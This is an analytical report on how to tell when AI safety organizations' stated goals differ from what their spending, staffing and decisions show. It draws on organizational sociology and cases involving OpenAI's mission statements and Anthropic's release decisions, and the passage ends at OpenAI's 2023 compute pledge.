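# Stated and actual goals in AI safety organizations, and how to tell when they differ

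## Why an organization's stated and actual goals can differ

AI safety organizations say they work to reduce the harm artificial intelligence could do, from everyday misuse to the loss of human control over very capable systems. They include research institutes, groups that test AI models, campaigners, the foundations that pay for much of this work, and several large AI developers whose founders gave them a safety mission. They disagree on many issues, including how far governments should regulate AI, but all of them ask donors, lawmakers, recruits and the public to trust them because of their stated goals.

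An organization's stated goal is the purpose it gives in its charter, tax filings, website or public promises. Its operative goal is what its spending, staffing and decisions show it is trying to achieve. The two can differ for many reasons, only some of them discreditable. Sociologists and management scholars have studied this gap for decades in hospitals, schools, charities and companies. Their classic studies did not cover AI safety organizations, so applying the findings to them relies on analogy, though the analogy is fairly close.

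### Official and operative goals

The distinction goes back to 1961, when the sociologist Charles Perrow published *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations*. Perrow complained that most researchers took official statements of goals at face value and questioned only the means. He wanted them to look at the goals that show up in operating policies. Perrow's "official goals," which this report calls "stated goals," are the general purposes found in charters, annual reports and public statements.

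Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general". A charter does not specify which of many routes to the goal the organization will take, or how competing goals rank. The longer version of the passage on the quotation site Quotewise adds the unofficial goals that groups inside an organization pursue for themselves. Perrow's main example was the general hospital. Its stated purposes are patient care, teaching and research, but some of the people who run it may value it mainly for something else and use it for that too.

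A stated goal can be too broad to determine what an organization does. For example, a hypothetical institute's charter might commit it to "ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity". If its researchers find a new way to detect dangerous abilities in AI models, the institute could publish the method so that every developer can use it, or keep it quiet so that nobody learns how to get around it. It could hire mathematicians or lobbyists, and it could accept or refuse money from an AI company. All of these choices are compatible with the charter, so the people who make them, in budget meetings and hiring rounds, decide the institute's operative goal.

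Vagueness helps official goals win support. Kerr calls them "high acceptance, low quality" because they offend nobody but give little direction. Kerr's example is "All Americans are entitled to health care." An operative version would have to specify where the money comes from and which other goals must wait, and each detail would lose supporters. Voters tend to punish candidates who are that specific, so candidates avoid it. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, a set of university course notes, draws a similar distinction between official goals, which supply legitimacy, and operative goals, which direct employees, guide decisions and give a standard for judging performance. A vague mission statement is therefore normal, and an outsider can infer almost nothing from it about the organization's honesty.

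### Why organizations build structures they do not use

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) set out the theory on which most later work rests. Researchers had repeatedly found that an organization's formal structure, meaning its departments, job titles, policies and rules, had little to do with its daily work. People broke the rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to coordinate anyone. Meyer and Rowan wanted to explain why organizations build so much formal structure when it does so little to organize work.

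Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them. People in modern societies share ideas about what a proper organization has, such as a personnel department, certified professionals, and a safety program. Meyer and Rowan call these ideas "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether they help the work. An organization that lacks the expected parts looks negligent. A company needs "No Smoking" signs whether or not anyone enforces them. It also benefits from employing economists, because their analyses reassure investors even if no one reads them, and let managers show after a failure that they had been prudent.

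An organization that adopts the parts outsiders expect gains legitimacy, meaning that outsiders accept it as proper and deserving of support. Legitimacy brings money, staff and protection from awkward questions. Meyer and Rowan observe that governments and the public keep funding schools and hospitals largely regardless of whether the schools educate students or the hospitals cure patients.

The structures that outsiders expect an organization to have are general, so following their rules to the letter often gets in the way of its particular work. A standard curriculum, for example, may not suit the pupils in the room. Outsiders also want different things, and an organization that tries to please them all ends up with parts that contradict one another. Refusing the demands would lose it support, and cutting itself off from outsiders would leave it unable to manage its dealings with them.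 If its leaders admitted that the structure does not fit the work, they would discredit the structure. If they promised reform, they would concede that the present arrangement is defective.

Meyer and Rowan argue that many organizations keep their formal structure but let the work diverge from it, which they call decoupling. Managers delegate to professionals and do not supervise them closely. They keep goals vague and define them by activities rather than results. For example, hospitals "treat, not cure", and schools produce students rather than learning. They also collect little data on outcomes, and they minimize inspection or make it a formality because close inspection would expose the gap between structure and work.

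In this theory, outsiders help sustain decoupling, the gap between an organization's stated goals and what it does. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments accept credentials and ambiguous goals at face value, because a settled relationship is easier to maintain than constant checking. A funder who never asks for results also contributes to the gap.

Outsiders now expect an AI developer to have a safety team, a published policy on dangerous capabilities, some outside testing and perhaps a board committee. A developer without them looks reckless. But outsiders can't tell from the existence of these measures whether anyone in the company has ever delayed a release because of them.

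Meyer and Rowan offered a theory with examples and a list of hypotheses for others to test. They took no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society worse. A strong reading of the theory, in which most adopted policies are not carried out, has not held up well.

### Two kinds of decoupling

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell revised the idea in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), a review of existing research. They argue that growing demands for accountability and transparency press organizations to follow their policies, so they distinguish two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organization adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries the policy out faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve its goal. Bromley and Powell think the second kind has become the more common and consequential of the two,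 and that the usual definition of decoupling had obscured it.

*Decoupling revisited* (Bromley, Hwang and Powell, 2012) found both kinds among ordinary charities. The researchers interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area and asked whether they had a strategic plan, a document that sets goals and a path to them. Eighty leaders discussed a plan in enough detail to classify. In 24 cases the plan went unused, and one leader called it a "doorstop". In 49 it shaped the daily routine, but the leaders could not know for certain whether it helped their mission. The figures rely on the leaders' own accounts, and the researchers agreed on how to classify a plan's use only 74% of the time, so the exact split deserves little weight. Still, more plans were in use than unused, the opposite of what the older theory would lead one to expect.

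Bromley and Powell predict three consequences of means–ends decoupling, all of which come from trying to monitor and evaluate work whose link to the goal is unclear.

1. *Internal structures grow more complex.* Somebody has to produce the evidence that evaluators ask for. Bromley and colleagues cite Michael Power's work on auditing, which treats new audit committees and audit officers as a sign of decoupling.
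2. *The organization stays in a state of perpetual reform.* If no result can show that the present arrangement works, no result can end the search for a better one. A youth group's director compared its planning to "painting the Golden Gate Bridge".
3. *Resources move away from core goals.* Time that staff spend on plans, indicators and reports is time they do not spend on the work. Several of the Bay Area directors complained of exactly this.

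Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to counting the second kind as decoupling, because doing so combines two different problems. In their view, an unimplemented policy is a legitimacy problem, because outsiders who start monitoring will see the gap and punish it. An ineffective policy is a technical problem of costs, performance and design, which closer monitoring of compliance will not fix. They also doubt that goals stay stable long enough for anyone to measure how far an organization is from meeting them, since organizations often discover their goals by finding out what they can do.

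The objection about labels matters mainly to theorists, but the point about remedies matters in practice, because an outsider can confirm that an organization kept its promises without learning whether they were worth keeping. Fixing one gap may even widen the other. Frank Wijen, whose article Haack and Schoeneborn were answering, argued that strictly enforcing a standard can limit progress toward its purpose. Research on the means–ends gap has continued regardless. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), for instance, examines it in corporate social responsibility.

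### Mission drift and front groups

Both kinds of decoupling describe a gap at a given time. Such a gap can open through mission drift, in which the operative goal gradually moves away from the stated one without an announced decision to change it. An institute that tells its donors it is giving up technical research for policy work has changed its mission rather than drifted, and donors who dislike the change can leave. Sociologists described drift in classic studies under the name "goal displacement".

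In Kerr's explanation, people find out which activities are rewarded and do those, often to the near exclusion of the rest. Universities hope for good teaching but promote professors for publications, so professors sensibly put research first, even if nobody has decided that teaching no longer matters.

A front group presents itself as independent but is created, funded or directed by a sponsor it does not clearly disclose. The tobacco industry's front groups are the best-documented examples. Taking outside money or agreeing with donors does not make an organization a front group, and a trade association that lobbies openly for its member companies is not one either.

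Asking whether the leaders know about the gap and whether the organization hides it from outsiders helps to separate the four ideas. The table gives the usual answers for each idea, with an invented example.

| | Do the leaders know? | Does the organization hide it? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy–practice decoupling | Usually, though not always in a large organization | Often, or outsiders simply do not look | A developer promises outside testing before each release, then gives the testers two days and launches before they report. |
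| Means–ends decoupling | Often not; they may have doubts but no way to settle them | No; the work is in plain view and the proof of its value is missing | An evaluator runs every test in its protocol on schedule, but the tests do not detect the behavior that people fear. |
| Mission drift | Often not until late | Usually not, but outsiders see it only if they compare one year with another | An institute founded to study the control of advanced AI takes contracts to make chatbots more reliable. Five years on, the contracts fill most of its staff's time. |
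| Front group | Yes | Yes, by definition | A "citizens' alliance" on AI law takes its budget and its talking points from a company that its website never mentions. |

The definition is the same whether the company in the last row wants weaker rules or strict ones that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

Real cases will fit the table less neatly. Leaders who notice drift and keep quiet about it have moved from the third row toward deception, as has an evaluator that learns its tests are useless and keeps selling them.

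### What each organization needs from outsiders

Perrow suggested that an organization's operative goals depend on the tasks it most urgently needs to perform. Every organization must secure capital, legitimacy and skills, and must coordinate its work. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks are most pressing. In Perrow's scheme, those tasks predict who holds power, and the distribution of power sets the range of operative goals. It is therefore useful to ask what an AI safety organization cannot do without and who supplies it.

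A research nonprofit gets most of its money from grants. It needs donors, a tax status that encourages giving, the respect of other researchers, and staff who could often earn far more at a company. An advocacy group also needs donors, but most of all it needs lawmakers and reporters to listen, which they do more readily if the group seems to represent people besides its funders.

Evaluators, the outside bodies that test AI models or review developers' safety claims, are more constrained. To do thorough work, an evaluator needs access that only the developer can grant, and sometimes the developer's money as well. It also needs governments and the public to trust that neither affects its verdicts. It may lose the developer's support if it publishes a harsh report, and lose that trust if it publishes a string of gentle ones.

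Funders depend least on outsiders, since they already have the money. But they need good projects to support and candid news about how those projects are going, and candid news is hard to get from people who hope for another grant. Kerr lists the same problem as a common management folly, in which managers hope that subordinates will bring them bad news early but reward good news "whether it's true or not".

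Mission-founded developers, of which OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known, need the most outside support. Training a leading AI model takes more capital than charity provides, so they need investors and paying customers. They also need scarce engineers, some of whom joined for the mission, and patient regulators. These groups want different things. For example, investors may press for a quick release when safety staff want another month of tests. Meyer and Rowan expect an organization's formal structure and actual work to separate in this kind of conflict.

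### Why success in safety is hard to see

Meyer and Rowan thought some organizations were more prone to decoupling than others. They described a range from producers whose output anyone can inspect to organizations whose methods are uncertain and whose output is hard to appraise. A buyer can examine a car, and a court can condemn a defective one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Schools, government offices and research units are closer to the second end of the range, where survival depends more on confidence than on results.

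The results of much AI safety work are even harder to measure than those of a food bank, which can at least count meals. The largest goal of this work is to prevent certain events, most of which have never happened. Suppose ten years pass without an AI catastrophe. An institute may have helped to prevent one, someone else may have, or there may have been none to prevent. The institute's donors would see the same outcome in each case.

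Some of the work gives quicker feedback. An evaluator may find a flaw that a developer then repairs, and an advocacy group can see whether its bill passes. These are real achievements, but they are steps toward the goal. People must again use judgment to decide whether a given repair or law lowers the larger risk.

When results are hard to see, people count what they can, such as papers, models tested, researchers trained, and meetings with officials. Kerr shows how a convenient measure can replace the goal behind it. An insurance company tracked returned checks and letters of complaint to measure how accurately its staff paid claims. Customers rarely complained about being paid too much, so new employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", and accuracy would have appeared to improve in the company's records.

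The people best placed to evaluate a program are often the ones who launched it. Kerr notes that firms rarely test whether expensive training worked, because the department that would run the test is the one that argued for the training. A small field in which funders, researchers and evaluators know one another well could easily have the same problem.

### Gaps without bad faith

A gap between an organization's stated and actual goals does not prove dishonesty. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence displayed in decoupled organizations "is in no way fraudulent". Many people in these organizations believe in the mission and work hard, through informal means, to get good results.

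Some organizations want to do what they promised but lack the capacity. The leader of an infertility support group told Bromley and colleagues that its strategic plan had turned out to be "fantasies", because the group could not afford to hire the people the plan required. By contrast, the head of a youth center in the same study updated a plan once a year because other people wanted one, and admitted to not really seeing the point. Neither plan governed the group's work, and someone who looked only at the documents could not have told the two cases apart.

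Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied when gaps between policy and practice are deliberate and when they are accidental. They examined social responsibility policies at 17 multinational corporations, through 169 interviews with executives and 190 with outsiders such as campaigners, regulators and unions. They grouped companies of similar size in the same industry, including in each group at least one that carried out its policies and one that did so poorly. Where managers knew much more than outsiders about what the company was doing internally, gaps tended to be intentional and depended on what managers thought was in their interest. Where outsiders made conflicting demands, gaps tended to arise unplanned, as managers who read the situation differently each did what seemed sensible locally.

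Because the researchers chose their companies for the contrast, the study cannot show how common either pattern is. It does suggest asking, when an AI safety organization has a gap between its stated and actual goals, whether outsiders could have seen the gap and whether they were all asking for the same thing. A large developer may have both secrets to keep and outsiders who want different things from it, so faking and muddling can happen in the same organization. Crilly and colleagues also point out that secrecy hurts companies that do keep their word, since outsiders cannot tell them from the rest. Such companies have a reason to let outsiders look inside or to seek serious certification.

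A promise that an organization does not yet meet can also help it improve. Haack and Schoeneborn draw on studies of "aspirational talk", in which managers under suspicion publicly commit their company to a standard it does not yet meet. Critics can then hold the managers to that commitment, and practice may slowly follow. Haack and Schoeneborn do not say how often this happens, and a company that only wanted to delay could make the same promise. An outsider would have little evidence to judge by in the first year, but by the third or fourth there should be budgets, hires and decisions to compare with the promise.

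## Establishing what the organization promised

Before comparing an organization's conduct with its promise, a reader has to establish what the promise was, because organizations word their purpose differently for different audiences. OpenAI has stated its mission in a legal charter, nine yearly tax returns, a contract with investors and a website, and the wordings do not match. If a critic uses the strictest version and the company's press office uses the loosest, they will probably disagree about whether OpenAI kept its word.

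### How far each source binds

The table ranks the usual sources from most to least binding, for a US nonprofit.

| Source | Who can change it | What can happen if the organization ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (the legal charter) | Directors or members, by formal amendment | A state attorney general can take the directors to court |
| Agreement with a regulator | Usually only both sides together | The regulator can go to court over the terms |
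| Mission line on Form 990, the yearly public tax return | The organization, every year | The tax authority can weigh it when reviewing the tax exemption |
| Published policy | The organization, at any time | Usually bad publicity and little else |
| Website | The organization, at any time and without notice | Bad publicity, if somebody kept a copy |
| Founders' remarks to donors and recruits | The founders, simply by saying something else | A donor may sue, but must prove the promise and act in time |

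The order is a rule of thumb. OpenAI's directors are also the nonprofit's only members, and the members approve changes to its governing documents, so the same few people can propose and approve a new purpose. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which set conditions for the company's restructuring, ends only if both sides consent in writing. Judged by whose consent is needed, the memorandum is harder for OpenAI to escape than the purpose in its governing documents.

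A promise can also move up the table. In the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles on its website, the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The agreement with California requires the company to publish the Charter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, welcomes this as a renewed commitment but adds that the promise would legally bind the new company only if it were in the company's certificate, which it is not.

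Elon Musk's lawsuit shows how little protection the bottom row offers. Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years and later accused its leaders of turning to moneymaking without his knowledge. In May 2026, a jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). As Michigan Public (2026) pointed out, the jury never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the founding mission. The verdict therefore doesn't prove either side's case on that question.

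The most binding sources tend to be the vaguest, so a checker also needs the lower rows to learn what the organization meant by its purpose. The documents in the top rows can take some work to find. On its 2024 tax return, OpenAI wrote that it made no governing documents public "except as required by law", but it had filed its certificate and bylaws with California's charity registry in 2017. State registries are a good place to start with any US nonprofit.

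### Turning an aim into a claim that could fail

The aim of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity has no deadline, so nobody can directly check whether an organization has met it. A reader needs a narrower promise from the same organization, stating who will do what, how much, and by when.

OpenAI's agreement with California contains some promises that are easy to check and others that are not. OpenAI promises to "undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", which almost any activity would satisfy. It also promises that within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the chair of the safety committee will serve only on the nonprofit's board. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so anyone could check this promise a year later by comparing the two boards' lists of directors. The company also promises public reports on its progress "at least annually",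 which it would break by skipping a report but not by publishing a thin one.

Most organizations offer nothing so exact. Suppose a developer's website reads "We put safety before speed." A checker could sharpen the sentence in four steps:

1. Find a decision in which keeping the promise would cost something. Here it is the choice of a release date.
2. Find out who makes that decision.
3. Look for a number and a deadline in the developer's other documents, such as how long outside testers get with a model before launch.
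4. Write down, before looking at the evidence, what would show the claim to be false.

The resulting statement might read, "In 2027 the company will release no flagship model until outside testers have had it for 20 working days, and the head of safety will confirm this in writing." A launch on the twelfth day of testing would prove it false.

But the more precise sentence is the checker's interpretation, not something the company promised. In fairness, the checker should send it to the company and ask for corrections. If nobody replies, the checker should use the weakest reading that still means something. The sentence must keep phrases such as "we aim to" and "where appropriate", because cutting them turns an intention into a guarantee. The checker should also save a dated copy of the source and judge each decision by the version in force at the time.

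### OpenAI's mission, year by year

The IRS asks every charity that files Form 990 to describe its mission briefly. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) collected and compared OpenAI's answers for 2016 through 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | The goal is to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", and "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to share its plans openly. |
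| 2018 and 2019 | Drops the sentence about working in a larger community and sharing plans. |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole". |
| 2021 | The mission is now to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence". OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself instead of helping the world to build it. |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds a word, so that the AI "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". |

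The word "safely" was in only two of OpenAI's eight earlier filings, not in all of them as Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, although all eight mentioned safe AI in some form. There were also six wordings, so the statement changed five times, not six as in the title.

The label "2024" is also misleading. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on November 17, 2025, about three weeks after the restructuring closed. OpenAI had signed its 2023 return, which used the longer wording, in November 2024, so it could have settled on the new wording at any point in the year between.

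### What the missing word shows

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, noticed the change while reviewing OpenAI's new tax return. The edit removed both "safely" and the phrase about financial return from the mission as the company was reorganizing to attract investors. *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift* argues that the change signals that OpenAI is putting profits ahead of the safety of its products. Ebrahim also cites a report that OpenAI had disbanded its "mission alignment" team, and warns that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission does not mention it.

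The loss of the financial phrase seems to me the more revealing of the two, because the phrase was a fairly specific claim and outsiders had used it.

Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, quoted the phrase when it asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit arm had taken effective control of the charity. Groups that file later complaints can quote it only as past wording.

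OpenAI says that it rephrased the mission and that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". There is good evidence for this. An archived copy of the Charter shows that OpenAI was using the short wording on its website by November 2022. The 2024 return still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its description of the year's work. *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of the restructuring, says that the nonprofit and the business have the same mission.

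Brevity does not fully explain the edit, though, since keeping "safe" on the tax form would have added only one word. In the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a contract for investors, OpenAI also stated its mission in one sentence, but included the phrase "safe artificial general intelligence". It warned investors there that the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

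OpenAI's legal purpose did not change when the wording on its tax form did. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written before the restructuring, quotes the short wording from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, as amended in April 2020. For more than four years, the mission was worded differently in the articles and on the tax returns. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 still had the line about helping the world build safe AI. The only change to its governing documents that OpenAI explained on the 2024 return was a new name, and in its 2025 agreement with California, it agreed to keep the mission in its certificate as it stood.

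The larger legal change came earlier. The 2015 certificate, attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gave the purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and committed the corporation to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". By 2020 the purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, which is more ambitious and harder to check.

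On its own, the 2024 edit is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed. But it does show that OpenAI stopped making two statements, one about safety and one about money, on a form its chief executive signs under penalty of perjury.

### Anthropic's early remarks

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021. In 2022 two of them, Daniela and Dario Amodei, discussed the new company on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Dario Amodei reportedly said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, because studying the safety problems of frontier models requires having them. He also reportedly said that it should not race ahead, build bigger models than other organizations, or stir up excitement about giant models.

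Amodei was describing what the company should do, and gave no end date or measure of "ahead". Retelling the statement as a promise never to push the frontier of AI capabilities therefore overstates it. The remark about model size comes closest to a testable claim, but leading developers rarely publish the size of their models.

Anthropic has since become a frontier developer, valued at $380 billion in February 2026. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, critics objected that it had dropped what they understood as a commitment to pause development at certain levels of risk. The company said it made the change because a developer that holds back alone cedes ground to less responsible ones. This argument was about the policy, not the 2022 remarks, but it explains why the company might no longer stand by those remarks.

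The remarks count as a stated goal because a leader of the company said publicly what the company should do. They belong in the bottom row of the table and support at most the modest charge that Anthropic moved away from an intention its leaders had expressed. To call that change a broken commitment, a critic would need a written version of the intention, or evidence that the founders offered it to donors or recruits as a condition they could rely on.

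Private remarks need more care. One listener's memory is evidence of what that person understood, and it is stronger if notes from the time or a second listener support it. A recruit who took a job because of such a remark may have a fair grievance even if what was said was never the organization's goal.

### Practices that nobody writes down

Some organizations make few formal promises so that they have fewer to break. *Decoupling in a Different Way* (Desai, 2026) studied community policing in a nationwide panel of US law enforcement agencies. Outsiders can see whether officers do it, so an agency gains little by pretending. Desai proposed that such organizations sometimes avoid formal policies to keep expectations low and stay free to drop the practice later. As predicted, agencies that used the practice more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where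 agencies faced competing pressures. Desai found no support for the idea that powerful outsiders could push agencies to adopt policies faster as the practice spread.

The pattern fits a wish for flexibility, but it does not show what any police chief was thinking, and evidence about police departments is only weak evidence about AI companies. A small institute may have no written policy because nobody has had time to write one. Large AI developers, however, face many competing pressures and have obvious reasons to avoid commitments that would limit their choices.

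Counting only broken promises favors organizations that promise nothing. A developer that missed two of its 30 written commitments would look worse than a rival that made none. A fairer comparison covers the same topics for every organization, such as outside testing or publishing unfavorable findings, and records whether the organization has a written commitment, an unwritten practice, or neither on each topic.

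When an organization has made no promise, its past practice can serve as the baseline. Suppose an evaluator has published all its reports for three years without promising to. If it then withholds one, it should be able to explain the change, even though it has broken no promise. The checker can also ask the evaluator to put the practice in writing. A refusal shows donors and the public that they have no commitment to rely on, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

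## Comparing promises with spending, staffing and decisions

After finding a dated promise that could be broken, a checker has to work out what the organization was actually trying to do over the same period. Organizations don't publish their operative goals, so the checker has to infer them from budgets, staffing and decisions. Budgets are the easiest of these to misrepresent, and decisions that hurt the organization's other interests are the hardest.

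### Money and computing power

Money spent on one activity is not available for another, so an organization's budget is some evidence of its priorities. On Form 990, a US nonprofit divides its expenses among programs, management and fundraising, and describes its largest programs. If an institute says it exists for technical research but spends two-thirds of its program money on conferences, it should explain why. It may have a good reason, such as finding its researchers at those conferences.

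How an AI developer divides its computing power ("compute") is often a better sign of its priorities than how it divides its money, because research teams compete for a limited supply of chips. But outsiders rarely learn how compute is divided, and the line between safety work and product work is unclear. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell. A company can therefore increase its "safety" budget by relabeling work it would have done anyway. Its spending on safety work that brings in no revenue is a more useful measure.

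### Who gets hired, promoted and heard

Staffing is harder to relabel than spending. Someone checking an organization can look at which teams are growing, whether the head of safety reports to the chief executive, and what happened to the last person who asked for a delay. If a group calls itself a research organization but has hired six lobbyists and one researcher in two years, its hiring is better evidence of its goals than its name is.

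Staff departures get the most attention. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. They followed Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the company's work on controlling future superintelligent systems until they resigned in May. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

A list of people who left a company's safety teams shows little without a comparison, because AI researchers have many job offers and change employers for ordinary reasons. Anyone interpreting the list needs to know how large the teams were, how many replacements the company hired, and whether other teams lost staff at the same rate. Leike's resignation is stronger evidence than most because he ran the team, gave a reason at the time, and described a specific problem that others could confirm or deny.

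### Decisions in which two goals conflict

The best evidence comes from decisions in which the stated goal conflicted with money, growth or influence. If a developer publishes a safety paper that also attracts customers, the publication doesn't show which of the two it cared about. Holding back a finished product because of a risk is stronger evidence, because the developer gives up potential sales to do it.

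Suppose an advocacy group opposes AI regulation on behalf of small startups, and lawmakers then exempt startups from a bill that would still burden the group's largest corporate donor. If the group fights the bill as hard as before, startups were probably not its main concern, unless it can explain why the exemption would not work. A group that favors strict rules faces a similar test when a proposed rule would bind a developer its donors have invested in.

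In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and gave access only to selected technology partners so they could strengthen their defenses first. Safety and sales conflicted here, and Anthropic gave up at least some sales. It also gained publicity and closer ties with those partners, so it is hard to tell from outside how much it lost overall.

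A single decision proves little, because organizations publicize the choices that flatter them and critics collect the unflattering ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. To test that claim, a checker should list every major release, contract and funding round in a period before looking at how each turned out, and then also count the decisions in which Anthropic put revenue or its lead ahead of its mission.

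### Costly signals

Researchers in international relations have long studied how governments can convince rivals that they mean what they say. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied their ideas to AI. The paper defines costly signals as statements or actions that would lose the sender money, reputation or political standing if it backed down. An insincere organization would risk those losses, so costly signals are better evidence of its intentions than statements it could abandon without consequence. The table lists CSET's four types of costly signal, with invented examples for AI safety organizations in the last column.

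| Type | When the cost falls | CSET's example | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | When the sender breaks a public commitment | Public commitments to test AI models | An evaluator promises to publish every report, favorable or not |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | A developer builds a secure laboratory that has no other use |
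| Installment costs | In the future, for as long as the commitment lasts | Sustained verification of AI systems | A developer gives outside evaluators permanent desks and access |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can earn them back | Investments in more interpretable models | A developer funds work on explaining its models, which later helps it sell to banks |

A sender that ties its hands loses nothing until it breaks the promise, and little even then if nobody is watching. Up-front spending can also mislead. A company with no interest in safety might still pay for a laboratory if doing so would impress regulators enough. A checker has to ask what the organization got in return, and whether an insincere rival would have made the same purchase. CSET itself warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that some signals are unintentional.

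A commitment can become costly after an organization makes it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a June 5, 2026 national security directive ordering US agencies to drop AI suppliers that restrict how the government may use their products. Some policy experts saw it as a response to a legal battle between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A developer that had set such limits when they cost it nothing now had to choose between them and federal business, and its choice would be better evidence of its goals than the original promise.

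Anthropic provided a harder case in November 2026, shortly after its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

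The rise does not prove that the delay cost the company nothing, since investors were reacting to the whole announcement and may have liked the lower risk of an accident. But it is hard to argue after the rise that shareholders saw the delay as a sacrifice. The transfers look like the more convincing signal, because the company goes without those people's previous work for as long as they stay in their new jobs. Outsiders can check in a year whether they stayed. They can also check in January whether Anthropic extends the delay, which it says it may do if it is not satisfied with its progress.

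Critics can point to a smaller signal in the same announcement. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to build the next one, but Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait.

### Plans that companies announced and did not carry out

Individual cases leave room for argument about motives. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) measured policy–practice decoupling across hundreds of companies by studying share buyback plans, which state how many shares a company may buy. In a buyback, a company purchases its own stock and so returns cash to investors. In the 1980s, investors worried that managers were wasting that cash, and a buyback plan reassured them. A plan doesn't set a date for the purchases, so a board can adopt one and then buy few shares or none.

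The sample covered 412 large and medium-sized US companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990 they adopted 544 buyback plans, up from 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after a company adopted a plan, Westphal and Zajac divided the shares it bought by the shares it could still buy under the plan. In an average year with an open plan, companies bought 9% of the shares they could still buy. By a similar measure of plans from the previous ten years, they had left 57% of the shares unbought.

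Companies carried out less of their plans when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac combined four measures of that power: how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. The correlation was clear but modest, at −0.22. Companies also followed through less when their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had not followed through, which suggests that executives learned from one another that they could abandon plans without consequences.

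In earlier studies, Westphal and Zajac had found the same gap in long-term incentive plans, which companies adopted between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, ostensibly to tie the chief executive's pay to performance. In 54% of cases, the company never granted any shares under the plan. Investors bid up a company's stock when it announced a plan, by about as much whether or not the company went on to use it.

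A company that announces a buyback in good faith may still not carry it out, because its cash runs short or its share price climbs. *Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) describes a later study, which confirmed that some companies announce buybacks they never mean to carry out, but found that such plans are rare. This is compatible with Westphal and Zajac's finding, because they measured how much companies did, not what they had intended.

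Their method also works well for AI safety promises that state an amount. A checker records the promised amount on the day of the announcement, then each year divides what the organization has delivered by that amount. It also helps to find out whether anyone could overrule the chief executive.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company said it would give this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The promise was unusually concrete for an AI developer because it included a percentage, the amount of compute it applied to and a time frame.

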